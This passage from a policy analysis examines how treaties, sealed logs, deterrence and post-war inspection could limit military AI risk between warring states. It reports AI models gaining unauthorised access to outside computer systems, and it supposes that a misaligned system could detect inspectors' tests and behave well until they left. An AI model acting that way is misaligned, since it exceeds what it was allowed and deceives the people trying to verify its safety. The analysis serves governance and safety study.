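| Deterrence halves each state's chance, but secrecy makes each system twice as dangerous | 23% |
| Deterrence halves each state's chance, with five states instead of two | 27% |

Secrecy could cancel the whole benefit of deterrence. A government that fears exposure has reason to employ fewer people on the project, and those it leaves out may include the people who would have checked whether the system was safe. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. It would have to double the danger of each system to cancel the gain from halving the number of attempts, which seems like a lot, but a smaller effect would still reduce the gain.

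The risk also depends on the number of states. Five rivals under a deterrent that looks adequate for two pose more risk than two rivals with no deterrent.

### Whether fear of losing control would restrain a builder

Fear of the system itself may deter A's leaders even without a postwar penalty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of disaster sustains restraint no matter how long cheating stays hidden. There is also some evidence of such caution in practice, though it comes from companies that were not fighting a war. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

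Fear of the system is a stronger deterrent than fear of inspectors because winning the war does not remove it. Suppose A's leaders consider a catastrophe five times as bad as victory would be good, and the forbidden system would raise their chance of victory from 0.2 to 0.9. They will refuse to build it if they think it has more than a 14 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. To deter them by inspection alone, the penalty had to be 47 times the value of victory. If the system would raise their chance of victory only to 0.4, a risk above 4 percent is enough to stop them.

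The two fears can also combine. If the leaders in the second case put the risk at 3 percent, fear of the system offsets three quarters of the gain from building it. The penalty needed to deter them then falls from about 2.3 times the value of victory to 0.6 times. Delayed inspection may therefore be most useful against a government that is already worried about the system it would be building.

But the restraint depends on how large A's leaders believe the risk is, and existing tests cannot settle that question. An adviser who puts the risk at 1 percent will be hard to refute, and leaders in the middle of a war will welcome such a low estimate. The governments that go ahead will tend to be those that underestimate the danger, so their systems may be more dangerous than they expect.

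A's fear also restrains it less if it thinks B is already building. If each system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, A lowers the total risk only from 36 to 20 percent by holding back, and leaves B alone with a possibly decisive weapon. Fudenberg and Koh find that it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race for any lag, even when the danger is high. When two racers are evenly matched, one that slows down alone does not make the other's technology safer. Leaders who fear AI therefore still need wartime reassurance that sealed logs cannot give. For the same reason, the argument that racing for a decisive lead is self-defeating will do little to persuade a leader who believes the race has started.

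If a race is dangerous enough, the danger can even weaken an agreement to pause. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, but in the scenario behind the model, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With those risks, a government that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. As safety research advances during the pause, racing becomes less deadly, and from month 6.1 a government would be willing to carry out its threat. But unless monitoring becomes cheaper than in the main example, the agreement can hold only until month 10.4.

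Gan reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh partly because they make different assumptions about the risk of cheating while a rival holds back. In Gan's game, a country always prefers this to mutual restraint, so it can exploit a rival's fear. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, racing is too dangerous for a firm even if its rival holds back. Fear of AI therefore protects an agreement best when each government fears its own system as well as its rival's.

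### What the records could still do

Some of the danger may still lie ahead when the war ends. A's system might be misaligned but not yet have had a chance to do harm, or A might still be keeping it under control. Inspectors could then learn from the logs that the system exists, when A trained it and roughly how large it is. If A has kept the training data and intermediate versions, specialists could study how the system came to behave as it does.

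Inspectors could not confiscate every copy of the system, but they could pressure A to disconnect it from A's weapons and power grid, and they could watch the large data centres where many copies could run. B could also look for weaknesses in its own networks that the system might have found.

Stored records can reveal a problem months after it occurs, as a recent peacetime case shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering records for METR, it came across transcripts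 that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found no other incidents as serious. The company notified everyone affected. Anthropic took seven months to find the fourth incident even though it held all the records and was looking for the problem, whereas A's government might prefer that nobody looked.

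Those transcripts also recorded how the models were used, whereas the sealed logs proposed for treaties mostly record how chips trained them. Inspectors tracing a dangerous system after a war would want both kinds of record, but records of use would contain far more military secrets.

Inspectors who found the system would still not know whether it was safe. They would need to test it, and a system that recognised the tests might behave well until the inspectors left. So they would have to treat it as dangerous without proof, and A might reasonably object if the system had worked well for years.

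The potential benefit of containment depends on timing and access. In the earlier example, deterrence left a risk of about 12 percent. Suppose that half of the danger from each system comes after the war, and that inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding each system and contain half of those they find. The total risk then falls to between 10 and 11 percent. If inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding each system and contained 80 percent of those they found, the risk would fall to about 8 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but containment after the war cannot reduce the half of the danger that comes during the fighting.

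B could deal with that half in time only if A warned it. If A's engineers realised in the second year of the war that they were losing control of the system, B would need to know at once to protect its networks or help shut the system down. But the threat of punishment gives A's leaders a reason to keep quiet. The agreement could offer leniency to a state that gave an early warning, and keep a channel open for such warnings, perhaps like the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents. The leniency would probably be worth a slight loss of deterrence, because by the time anyone opened the logs, a warning would be useless.
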